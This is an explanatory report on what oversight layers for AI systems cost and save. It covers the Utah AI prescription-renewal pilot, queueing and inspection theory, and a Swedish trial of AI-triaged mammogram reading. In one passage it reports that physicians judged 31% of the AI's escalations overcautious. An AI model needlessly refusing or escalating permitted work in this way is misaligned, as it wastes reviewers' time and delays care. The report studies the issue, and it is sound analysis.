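# Oversight layers for AI systems: what they cost, and how design decides whether they slow decisions or save work

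## What an oversight layer is and how its cost is counted

An oversight layer is a distinct step at which a person, a committee or a second system checks an AI system or its output, and can change or stop it. Hospitals, government offices and software companies have been adding such steps as AI does more of their drafting and decision-making. Critics say these steps add another delay to every decision, while defenders say they are the last point at which a mistake is easy to catch.

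### Approving a tool and checking its work

In a hypothetical hospital, physicians use an AI tool to draft treatment plans for high blood pressure. A committee first reviewed the tool's test results and approved it for adults, except pregnant patients. This is *system-level approval*, a decision about whether physicians may use the tool at all and on what conditions. When the tool later drafts a plan for a 70-year-old man, his physician reads it, lowers a dose and signs. This is *case-level review*, which means checking individual outputs, one by one or by sample. Neither can replace the other, because the committee never sees this patient, and his physician cannot tell from a single plan that the tool gets the dose wrong for one patient in fifty.

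The timing of a check also affects how much delay it causes and whether it can stop an error from reaching a patient. The physician checks before the plan takes effect, so the patient waits for the signature. Suppose a pharmacist also reviews twenty signed plans at the end of each month. Nobody waits for that review, but any error the pharmacist finds has already reached a patient, and the pharmacist can only limit the damage and press for a change to the tool.

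Utah is testing both system-level oversight and review of individual decisions on real prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list. That permission is the system-level part. Physicians also review individual renewals. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterwards, and after that physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

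*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers who met at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, defines human oversight of an AI system as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in the system's use for a specific task. This involves more than signing off decisions. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer, because nobody gave them that duty, and neither is a reader who has no power to stop anything.

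Their worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist overrides a wrong finding for one patient, and a governance committee that sees a pattern across many patients restricts the tool to certain groups. The definition covers only people, but "oversight layer" also includes a second system, such as a program that compares every drafted prescription with the patient's allergy list.

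It is harder to decide where case-level review belongs when the AI is an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions. An agent might read a patient's message, look up recent blood tests and send an order to the pharmacy. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels of autonomy, from supplying information to managing care adaptively. The important distinction is between the third level, at which the AI prepares an order and a person authorises each one, and the fourth, at which the AI may act within set bounds without case-by-case authorisation. From the fourth level up, oversight therefore depends more on the original approval and any later review.

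Oversight can fall between checking everything and checking nothing. In *review by exception*, routine cases pass under set rules and only flagged ones go to a person. For example, Doctronic's system must send a renewal to a physician when it finds conflicting information about the patient. An organisation can also sort its tools or cases into *risk tiers* and set the amount of review for each tier by the harm an error could do. A tool that drafts appointment letters would sit in a low tier, and one that sets insulin doses in a high one. The American Medical Association took this approach in October 2026 and, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, wants the rigour of review to reflect what happens if the AI fails.

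### What a layer costs

The most visible cost is *working time*, the time a reviewer spends on the check itself, such as the six minutes the physician needs to read a treatment plan. An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much working time its oversight will take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more checking.

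*Waiting time* is the time a case sits idle before a reviewer reaches it. A plan that arrives at 10 a.m. and isn't opened until the physician finishes clinic at 4 p.m. has waited six hours for a six-minute review. The two costs also affect each other. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer with a queue of tasks, where extra minutes spent on one draft delay every task behind it. In that model, a draft is worth reviewing only when its risk of error is high enough to justify delaying the other work.

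An oversight layer also produces *false alarms*, which are correct outputs that a check stops. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's AI escalated 28% of renewal requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious, or nearly nine needless escalations for every hundred requests. False alarms take up reviewers' time just as real errors do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on US food-assistance payments, assumes that each AI flag takes five minutes to review, whether it is true or false. If each flag takes two and a half minutes instead, ordinary review of risky categories costs a median of 8.0 times as much as a combination of ordinary review and AI flags. If each flag takes ten minutes, the ratio falls to 4.2.

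False alarms also cause *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many unimportant ones. A physician who has dismissed twenty pop-ups about harmless drug combinations may well dismiss the next one, even if it warns of a dangerous combination. That would be a *miss*, an error that the check lets through.

The last cost is diluted responsibility, which is the hardest to quantify. The physician signs a little faster because a committee approved the tool, and the committee worries a little less because a physician signs every plan. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of an AI hiring system and found a risk of this kind between two formally designated overseers. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

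A second signature adds least when the second reviewer relies on the first. An *independent check* avoids this because the second checker works without knowing the first one's answer. For example, a second radiologist reads the scan before opening the first one's report. When the first reviewer is a machine, the risk is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, as when a tired doctor signs an AI-written visit note that leaves out an allergy. Automation bias also makes it harder to interpret the encouraging result from Utah, where physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The physicians saw each recommendation before judging it and used information the AI had gathered, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether the recommendations were sound or the physicians accepted them too easily.

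An AI reviewer can also miss errors when it underestimates how often the drafter makes them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short briefs against company filings. When told that the AI drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. The share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%.

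### What a layer buys

The errors an oversight layer catches count as a benefit. In the Utah figures, physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before agreeing to 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. Not all of those renewals would have been mistakes, but some might have been.

Catching an error early also saves *rework*, which is work redone or repaired later because nobody caught the error at first. If a wrong dose reaches the pharmacy counter, the pharmacist has to phone the clinic, the physician has to write a new prescription and the patient has to come back. Corrections made during the check count as working time. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) shows how these savings and costs can offset each other. Across five hospitals, doctors who were the heaviest users of AI note-taking software saved more than half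 an hour of work a day, while a Californian psychotherapist and his colleagues spent time correcting their notes. Safety researchers quoted in the article worry about errors that clinicians fail to correct, since a later doctor may rely on the bad note.

Avoided harm is often the largest benefit of oversight and the hardest to see, because no one records a bleed that never happened. Learning is easier to observe. When reviewers report a problem, someone can fix its cause and prevent it in every later case. Utah has taken several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, off Doctronic's list after safety complaints, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. A change like this does more than having physicians catch the same problem patient by patient.

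A layer provides none of this unless the reviewer can do the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions from earlier work: the overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in a fit state to work (not exhausted, for example) and be motivated to do the work properly. They gave workshop participants 82 AI-graded test answers and 20 minutes to find the grading errors, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

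### Two positions

One objection to oversight layers is the delay they add. The blogger apenwarr, who runs the networking company Tailscale, writes in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026) that a half-hour software bug fix takes half a day once a colleague has to review it, and that nearly all the added time is spent waiting. Faster AI doesn't shorten that wait, and it adds more work to the queue. Inspectors also relax when they know that other inspectors will check after them, so extra layers slow the work while hiding the causes of its defects. In health care, Sri Adusumalli of the Philadelphia health system Penn Medicine says in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* that people are terrible at monitoring algorithms and that "there are not enough humans" to do it. Approving whole tools also takes money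 and time. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen points out that some hospitals cannot afford to evaluate AI themselves, and that central regulation may be too slow for some kinds of progress.

Defenders reply that the work a check seems to duplicate is often the work that matters. The Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot for this reason. The board sees each refill as a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions, and says patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks that good coding agents have made review more valuable, because the hard part of the job is now deciding whether to trust their code. Cohen, who worries about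 cost, adds that many medical AI tools would do far more harm than an ordinary medical device if they performed badly. Even apenwarr would not drop reviews without a replacement, and argues for building quality in earlier, until reviewers have nothing left to find.

### Why both columns have to be counted

Lijo gives an example of what goes wrong when people count only minutes. Two analysts each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst spends twenty-eight fewer minutes on the brief, but whoever later finds the two wrong figures will have to spend that time instead.

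The alternative is to calculate how much time an escaped error would have to take up for the check to be worthwhile. Suppose, in Lijo's example, that a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three defective tasks per hundred. Dividing 18 by 0.03 gives 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if each extra defect takes less than ten hours to deal with. Similarly, a review that adds 18 minutes to every case and stops three more errors per hundred is worthwhile if an escaped error takes more than ten hours to deal with. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could easily take that long, while a wrong colour on a slide plainly would not. However, time is a poor measure of the harm from a haemorrhage, and the calculation leaves out time spent waiting for the review.

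An organisation that counts only the errors caught will always find a reason to add another layer, because almost any layer catches something. The count can also hide failures. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors accumulate. When reviewers have more work than they can examine properly, review becomes nominal, and a drop in reported errors may only mean that they are checking less carefully. Counting only costs can hide the same problem. When patent examiners were promoted and allotted fewer hours per application, the hours alone would have shown an improvement, but the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less valid.

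### What different kinds of evidence are good for

Hardly any study measures both what oversight costs and what it saves, so the evidence has to be pieced together from different kinds of research. Theory can show what follows if reviewers tire or cases arrive in bursts, but finding out whether they do takes observation. Randomised clinical trials give the most trustworthy comparison of two ways of working, though only on average and only for the outcomes the researchers chose to follow. Individual cases can differ greatly from the average. Lijo's re-analysis of a randomised study of 246 software tasks put the average slowdown from using AI at 19% or 24%, depending on the method, yet the data were compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

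In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the errors and so know exactly how many a reviewer missed, but a miss harms no patient and participants have no real queue of work waiting. Observational studies in working hospitals include real queues, but wards that adopt a new check often change other things in the same months, which makes the effect of the check hard to isolate. Software records contain exact times for each step of a review, so they are excellent for measuring waiting time but nearly useless for judging whether the reviewer was paying attention.

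Institutional case reports describe how a layer runs in practice and are usually written by the people who run it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, is more candid than most. About three months into the pilot, it listed no serious safety incidents and said the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Accident investigations give the most detail on how several layers can fail together, but they happen only after a failure and don't record the days when the same layers worked.

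## What inspection and queueing theory predict

Critics of oversight layers quantify the delay with an old rule of thumb, which Avery Pennarun (apenwarr) repeated in March 2026: "Every layer of approval makes a process 10x slower." By this rule, a half-hour bug fix takes 5 hours with a colleague's review. It takes 50 hours (about a week) if a team of architects must first approve a design document, and 500 hours (12 weeks, or one fiscal quarter) if the work must also fit into another team's calendar.

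AI doesn't shorten these waits, even on larger jobs. A programmer might use it to finish a week's work in two hours, but the result is too large to review at once, so the programmer has to split it into pieces, each with a 5-hour review. The project takes a week again once someone asks for the missing design document.

apenwarr's case for building quality in earlier comes from W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose ideas about quality Japanese carmakers took up. Deming objected to inspection at the end of a production line partly because of its effect on everyone upstream. Suppose workers could avoid most defects by working 20% more slowly. They have little reason to do so when inspectors can throw out the ten bad widgets in every hundred at a cost of only 10%. Toyota, in this telling, dropped the inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the line on finding a defect.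 American manufacturers installed the same buttons, and nobody pressed them for fear of losing their jobs. apenwarr's example from software is automatic formatting, which did away with review comments about stray spaces.

The tenfold rule is an observation for which apenwarr knows of no theoretical basis and offers no measurements. A commenter on the forum Hacker News described a similar pattern in expense approvals, which take a day from an immediate manager, at least ten days from the next level up and a quarter from the level above that. Another commenter thought that any team needing five hours to review a simple fix was dysfunctional.

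A reader on the forum Lobsters replied to apenwarr that reviews not only catch errors but also make sure more than one person understands the code. The reader also doubted the factory comparison, arguing that writing software is more like designing a new car than assembling one, and that car designs go through rounds of review too. Someone on Hacker News, by contrast, called the idea that people learn the code through reviews "complete fiction" because, they said, nobody understands code they haven't changed themselves.

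Simulations estimate how far information could spread through code review. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) traced who could have passed information to whom through reviews at Microsoft, Spotify and Trivago. Under best-case assumptions, half of the participants at Spotify and Trivago could reach between 72% and 85% of all participants within four weeks. At Microsoft, information could spread to as many as 26,216 people. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (2025) repeated the analysis for open-source projects, and none exceeded the upper bound from the companies, measured as a share of participants. These upper limits show that review connects many people, but the simulations count a reviewer who glances at a change and approves it the same as one who learns from it.

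### When a check pays for itself

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the share of an AI tool's outputs that are wrong, *k1* the cost of checking one output, *k2* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *s* the share of errors the reviewer catches. Every check costs *k1*. It saves *k2* only when the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *p* × *s*. On average, then, checking pays when *p* × *s* × *k2* is greater than *k1*, or:

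*p* > *k1* / (*s* × *k2*)

If a check takes 3 minutes, checks catch 80% of errors, and each uncaught error takes 120 minutes to rework, the break-even error rate is 3 / (0.8 × 120), or 3.1%. Checking saves time if the tool is wrong more often than that. If the reviewer also learns something from each check, the value of that learning reduces the effective checking time (*k1*) and lowers the break-even rate.

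False alarms raise it. Suppose the reviewer wrongly stops a share *f* of the correct outputs, and each one costs *k3* to sort out. Checking then pays when:

*p* > (*k1* + *f* × *k3*) / (*s* × *k2* + *f* × *k3*)

If the reviewer stops 5% of correct outputs and each false alarm takes 20 minutes, the break-even rate rises from 3.1% to 4.1%.

Deming's version assumes an inspector who catches everything, so *s* drops out and the break-even rate is *k1*/*k2*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two examples from his book *Out of the Crisis*. A television manufacturer paid 30 cents to test each incoming circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set, so testing would pay if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were bad, but the company tested every circuit and lost nearly $18 on each 60-circuit set. In a department store, checking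 a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was one mistake in 2,000 transactions, and the actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked every transaction.

Under what Deming called the all-or-none rule, the cheapest choice is to inspect either every item or none, provided that every item is equally likely to be bad. Each check then saves or loses the same amount of money on average, so total cost falls or rises in a straight line as the inspected share grows.

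The rule depends on two conditions that matter more for AI than for circuits. Deming assumed that a later test would expose every defective part before the product shipped, so the worst outcome was a repair bill. The closest equivalent for a prescription is what happens when the patient takes it. He also assumed a stable defect rate, and his "no inspection" option still included enough inspection to confirm that the rate had not changed. An AI tool's error rate can shift when its developer updates it or when doctors start using it for different patients.

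Occasional sampling is good for noticing such shifts but poor at stopping individual errors. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives the example of a supplier with three bad parts in its last million. A new batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects without any inspection, and the buyer would have to inspect 260 parts to raise that to 99.7%. Randomness matters as much as the low error rate. When physicians in Utah review a random 5% of AI prescription renewals after the fact, they can find at most about 5% of the errors, but over enough months they can tell whether the tool is getting worse.

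### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 2% are wrong, with the same checking time, catch rate and rework as above. If nobody checks, the 20 errors cause 2,400 minutes of rework. Checking everything takes 3,000 minutes, catches 16 errors and saves 1,920 minutes of rework, so the reviewers spend 1,080 minutes more than they save. This happens because the 2% error rate is below the break-even rate of 3.1%.

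The result changes if someone can tell in advance which recommendations are risky. Say the riskiest 200 contain 70% of the errors, perhaps because they involve patients who take several drugs. Those 200 have an error rate of 7%, and checking them takes 600 minutes and saves 1,344. The other 800 have an error rate of 0.75%, and checking them would take 2,400 minutes to save 576. Deming's rule still applies, but to each group separately, which means checking all the risky recommendations and none of the others.

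The gain comes entirely from the sorting. Checking a random 200 would take 600 minutes and save only 384, because they would contain just four errors on average. The selection is worthwhile only if the chosen fifth contains at least 31% of the errors. Selecting by a tool's own confidence scores might achieve this, but only if the scores are lower when the tool is wrong.

So far, each uncaught error has taken two hours of somebody's time. If 5% of uncaught errors also cause harm, and each harm is valued at 6,000 minutes (100 hours), the expected loss from an uncaught error rises by 300 minutes, from 120 to 420, and the break-even rate falls to 0.9%.

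| What reviewers check | Time spent checking | Errors that get through | Total cost, rework only | Total cost with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 20 | 2,400 min | 8,400 min |
| The riskiest 200 | 600 min | 8.8 | 1,656 min | 4,296 min |
| All 1,000 | 3,000 min | 4 | 3,480 min | 4,680 min |

Checking everything is now much better than checking nothing, but still slightly worse than checking only the riskiest 200, because the error rate among the other 800 remains below break-even. The second comparison could easily change, because checking the low-risk 800 would also break even if each harm were valued at 7,600 minutes instead of 6,000, and nobody can value a harm that precisely.

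Baudin finds the logic of Deming's formula sound but has the same reservation about it. The cost of accepting a bad part is largely damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. He is confident, though, that the later a bad part is found, the more harm it does. A bad part found during assembly disrupts the line, one found at final test means taking the product apart, and one that reaches the market may hurt a customer. Two people can therefore agree on every measured quantity in the example and still disagree about how much to check, because one puts a higher value on the harm.

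### Prevention, inspection and failure

The break-even rule takes the error rate as given, while apenwarr and Deming want to lower it. In the example, halving the rate from 2% to 1% would save 1,200 minutes of rework a day without any checking, whereas checking the riskiest 200 would save a net 744 minutes. If an engineer needed 6,000 minutes to halve the rate, the reduced rework would make up for that time in five days.

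*Cost of quality*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, describes the four standard categories of quality costs. Prevention costs come from avoiding defects, and appraisal costs come from checking whether work meets requirements. Internal failure costs come from defects found before the customer receives the product, and external failure costs come from those found afterwards. For an AI tool, retraining the model is a prevention cost, and the time a physician spends reading its drafts is an appraisal cost. Correcting a draft before it goes out is an internal failure cost, and a wrong dose at the pharmacy counter is an external one.

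Surveys of companies fit this picture fairly well. Writing in Quality Magazine, Sower describes a survey of members of the society's quality management division, published in 2007. Among organisations that tracked these costs, those that spent more on prevention had lower internal and external failure costs, while those that spent more on appraisal had lower external failure costs only. This would be expected if inspection mostly finds errors before delivery rather than after it, while prevention removes them. *The relationship between quality and quality cost for a manufacturing company* (2004) also found lower failure costs where prevention and appraisal spending were higher, but did not separate the two.

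None of this proves that prevention caused the savings. Only about a third of the organisations in Sower's survey tracked the costs systematically, and those were probably better run to begin with. The same doubt applies to the finding in *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) that companies which adopt quality costing succeed in reducing their quality costs. Hospitals and other buyers of AI also have less control over prevention than a carmaker, which can redesign its own production line. They often have to wait for the vendor to fix a tool, and until then checking may be their only defence.

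### How long a case waits

The calculations above include working time but not waiting, which was apenwarr's main complaint. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and reviews that vary randomly in length. If the reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the day, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time. That is one review time at 50% load, four at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%.

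A physician who needs six minutes per treatment plan can review ten an hour. If five plans arrive each hour, the average wait is six minutes. If nine arrive, it is 54 minutes, and at nine and a half it is nearly two hours. Random arrivals come in bunches, and a reviewer with time to spare clears each bunch before the next one. At 90% load the reviewer has hardly any spare time, so a bunch from the early morning can still delay cases at lunch.

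Queueing theory partly explains the tenfold rule. At 90% load, a case spends nine review times waiting and one under review, or ten in all. If a colleague who is that busy needs half an hour to review a bug fix, the fix takes five hours to get through, which matches the first step of the ladder. The theory doesn't explain the later steps, because waits at successive reviewers add up, and three such reviewers would take about 15 hours in total, far short of 500. For the delay to reach a quarter of a year, reviews at the upper layers would have to take much longer, or the reviewers would have to be seldom available.

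Changes can wait a long time for review even when there is little work, because reviewers check the queue infrequently. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that most developers set aside time for reviews at most twice a day. If a reviewer looks at the queue every five hours, the average change waits two and a half hours even if it is the only one there. Adding reviewers with the same habit would not help much, but checking more often would. Another commenter gets a notification for each request and usually starts the review within two minutes. The software developer McQuaid (2026) shortens the wait by approving a change with comments attached and trusting the author to deal with them before merging it.

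The distinction also settles a dispute about whether faster AI helps. One commenter on Hacker News argued that a developer who saves three hours can start on something else while the first change waits for review, so more work gets done overall. Another replied that nobody can fill a queue faster than it drains. The first argument holds until reviewers have no time to spare, and then the second applies. Past 100% load, the formula no longer gives an answer because the queue grows without limit. *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 essay on AI-written code, cites OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Some become too outdated to use before anyone reads them. One solution the essay describes is to restrict submissions, as another project does by automatically closing proposals from people who aren't already trusted.

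Waiting also depends on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that multiplies the wait by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c*² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its average. In the simplest queue, *c*² is 1, so the factor is also 1 and the wait doesn't change. If every review took the same time, *c*² would be zero and the wait would halve.

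AI can increase this variation even as it lowers the average task time. In one of the paper's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on the draft, but in 15% of cases an error escapes and later requires a long repair. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. With nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about five hours for manual work and three with AI, because the manual team is so close to capacity that the saving in average time matters more than the occasional long repair. The figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to record its own repair times to know whether AI would shorten or lengthen its waits.

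Congestion also raises the break-even rate, because *k1* must then include the delay to other cases. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of θ/(κ*K*), where θ is the cost of reviewer time including that delay, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that escapes. This threshold has the same form as *k1*/(*s* × *k2*), except that its numerator rises as the queue grows.

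When risky drafts become more common in the model, the extra review they need lengthens the queue, and each minute of review then holds up more drafts. A reviewer who minimises total cost now lets through any draft with less than a 33% chance of error, up from about 11%. The model produces this result without assuming that reviewers are lazy or trust the AI too much. If real reviewers behave like this, telling them to be more careful won't achieve much on a busy day, but giving them fewer cases might.

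### Adding a second checker

When errors still get through, the natural response is to add another check. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if the second also misses 10% of the errors the first one missed. In that case, out of 1,000 errors, the first misses 100 and the second catches 90 of those, leaving 10. But the errors the first checker missed are unlikely to be typical, so the second checker's 10% rate may not hold for them.

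Suppose 900 of 1,000 errors are obvious and 100 look plausible, and each of two checkers catches every obvious error and none of the plausible ones. Each therefore misses 10%, and together they still miss 10%, even if they work separately. For their miss rates to multiply, the second checker must not see the first's answer, and the two must also have different blind spots. Two copies of the same AI model may share blind spots, which makes them a doubtful pair.

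A second check is weaker when the checker has already seen the first answer, as when a second nurse confirms a dose that the first has just read aloud. apenwarr adds that a second team of inspectors may not want to find too many defects, because the first team are their friends and may lose their jobs.

Layers that examine different things are less exposed to this problem. On Lobsters, a reader defending apenwarr pointed out that the higher layers in a company usually review design documents or business cases and never see the code. A committee that tests an AI tool on past patients is likely to miss different errors than a physician who knows the patient in the room.

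A second check has fewer errors left to find, even if it is perfectly independent of the first. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, a full first check leaves four errors, a rate of 0.4%. That is below the break-even rate of 0.9%, so a second full check would cost more than twice what it saved, even with harm included. A second check of only the 200 riskiest recommendations could still save more than it cost, because the first check leaves 2.8 errors among them, a rate of 1.4%.

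Extra approvals also stop good work. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with "polyarchies", where any one unit can approve it. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If two reviewers must both approve, 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones get through. If either can approve, the figures are 99% and 36%.

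Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends partly on how many recommendations are wrong. Among 1,000 AI recommendations with 20 errors, the first of these reviewers stops 16 wrong recommendations and 98 correct ones. The second stops about three more wrong ones and 88 more correct ones. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the second approval is worthwhile only if letting a wrong recommendation through does at least 28 times or so as much harm as stopping a correct one. That may well be true for a blood thinner prescription, but it surely isn't for an appointment letter.

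Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also account for the cost of reviews. A hierarchy needs fewer reviews because the second level never sees what the first rejected. At the approval rates above, it uses an average of 1.2 reviews for a bad project and 1.9 for a good one, while a two-person committee always uses two. The committee is faster because its members can work at the same time, and a hierarchy causes the longest delay of the arrangements they compare. Whether to ask two reviewers at once or one after the other therefore depends on whether saving reviewers' time matters more than avoiding delay.

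In their model, the best number of levels falls when reviews cost more or when the projects coming in are better. An AI tool should therefore need fewer approvals as it improves, but improvement depends on the size of the losses as well as their number. If a new version makes half as many errors and each one does twice the damage, the case for removing a level is about as weak as before. The model also assumes that reviewers judge equally well however many others there are, which apenwarr doubts. If each added level makes the others less careful, the best number of levels is lower than the formula gives.

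## Clinical trials in which AI shares the reviewing

Checking only the riskiest cases saves work if those cases can be identified in advance. Breast screening is a good test of this because nearly all the women screened are healthy, yet many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,300 second readings to find each extra cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

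A large randomised trial in Sweden used an AI score to decide which mammograms got a second reading. Clinics in Kenya tried the reverse, with an AI system checking clinicians' work.

### How the Swedish trial sorted mammograms

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) recruited women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer took a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to ordinary double reading or to the AI procedure. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman for more tests.

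The radiologists knew Transpara's score when they read the image. For scores of 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, which they looked at after first reading the image without the marks. If the score was in the highest 1%, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial team deliberately showed radiologists the AI's score, which invites automation bias. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. MASAI didn't compare this approach with revealing the AI's result only at the consensus meeting, where two radiologists settle doubtful cases.

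In both groups, the second radiologist in a double reading could see the first one's conclusion, as is normal in that part of Sweden, so the second reading wasn't an independent check. MASAI therefore can't show how the AI procedure would compare with two radiologists reading independently.

Lång and colleagues analysed the first 80,033 women. Radiologists did 46,345 readings for the 39,996 women in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 they did for the 40,024 women in the comparison group. The saving fell short of half because 2,875 mammograms scored 10 and got a second reading, and because doubtful cases still went to consensus meetings. Almost equal numbers of cases went to these meetings, 1,584 with AI and 1,576 without, although the team had worried that radiologists reading alone would refer more.

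Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, and 208 of them were in the 7.2% of mammograms that scored 10, a rate of one cancer in every 14 mammograms. Among the 30,464 mammograms that scored 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. By the break-even rule, a second reading is far easier to justify at one in 14 than at one in 5,000.

These counts make the AI look slightly better than it is, because they include only cancers that a radiologist found, and most low-scoring mammograms had just one reader. In earlier studies that used the same version of Transpara on old mammograms, it gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared between screenings.

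It is also unclear whether 44% fewer readings means 44% less work, because Lång and colleagues didn't measure time. They estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. But the readings saved were second readings of the mammograms least likely to show anything, which may well be the quickest to read, so the saving could be smaller. Waiting time wasn't among the trial's outcomes.

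### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Removing a check always saves work, so MASAI's main outcome was a measure of what screening had missed, based on *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. In 20–30% of cases, the earlier mammogram turns out to show highly suspicious signs.

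*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomised 105,934 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the comparison group had 1.76. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts as 82 among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872.

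A difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The investigators had set out to test only whether the AI procedure would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. Since 18% is below that limit, they could conclude that the procedure was acceptable, but not that it was better. Two accounts of the trial make stronger claims than the data support. ecancer's article reports a 12% reduction as an effect of the AI, and in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% a clinically relevant improvement.

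The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. *Sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the comparison group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come with more false alarms.

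The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced in that time, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76. Some of the gap may be chance, but most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later or not at all.

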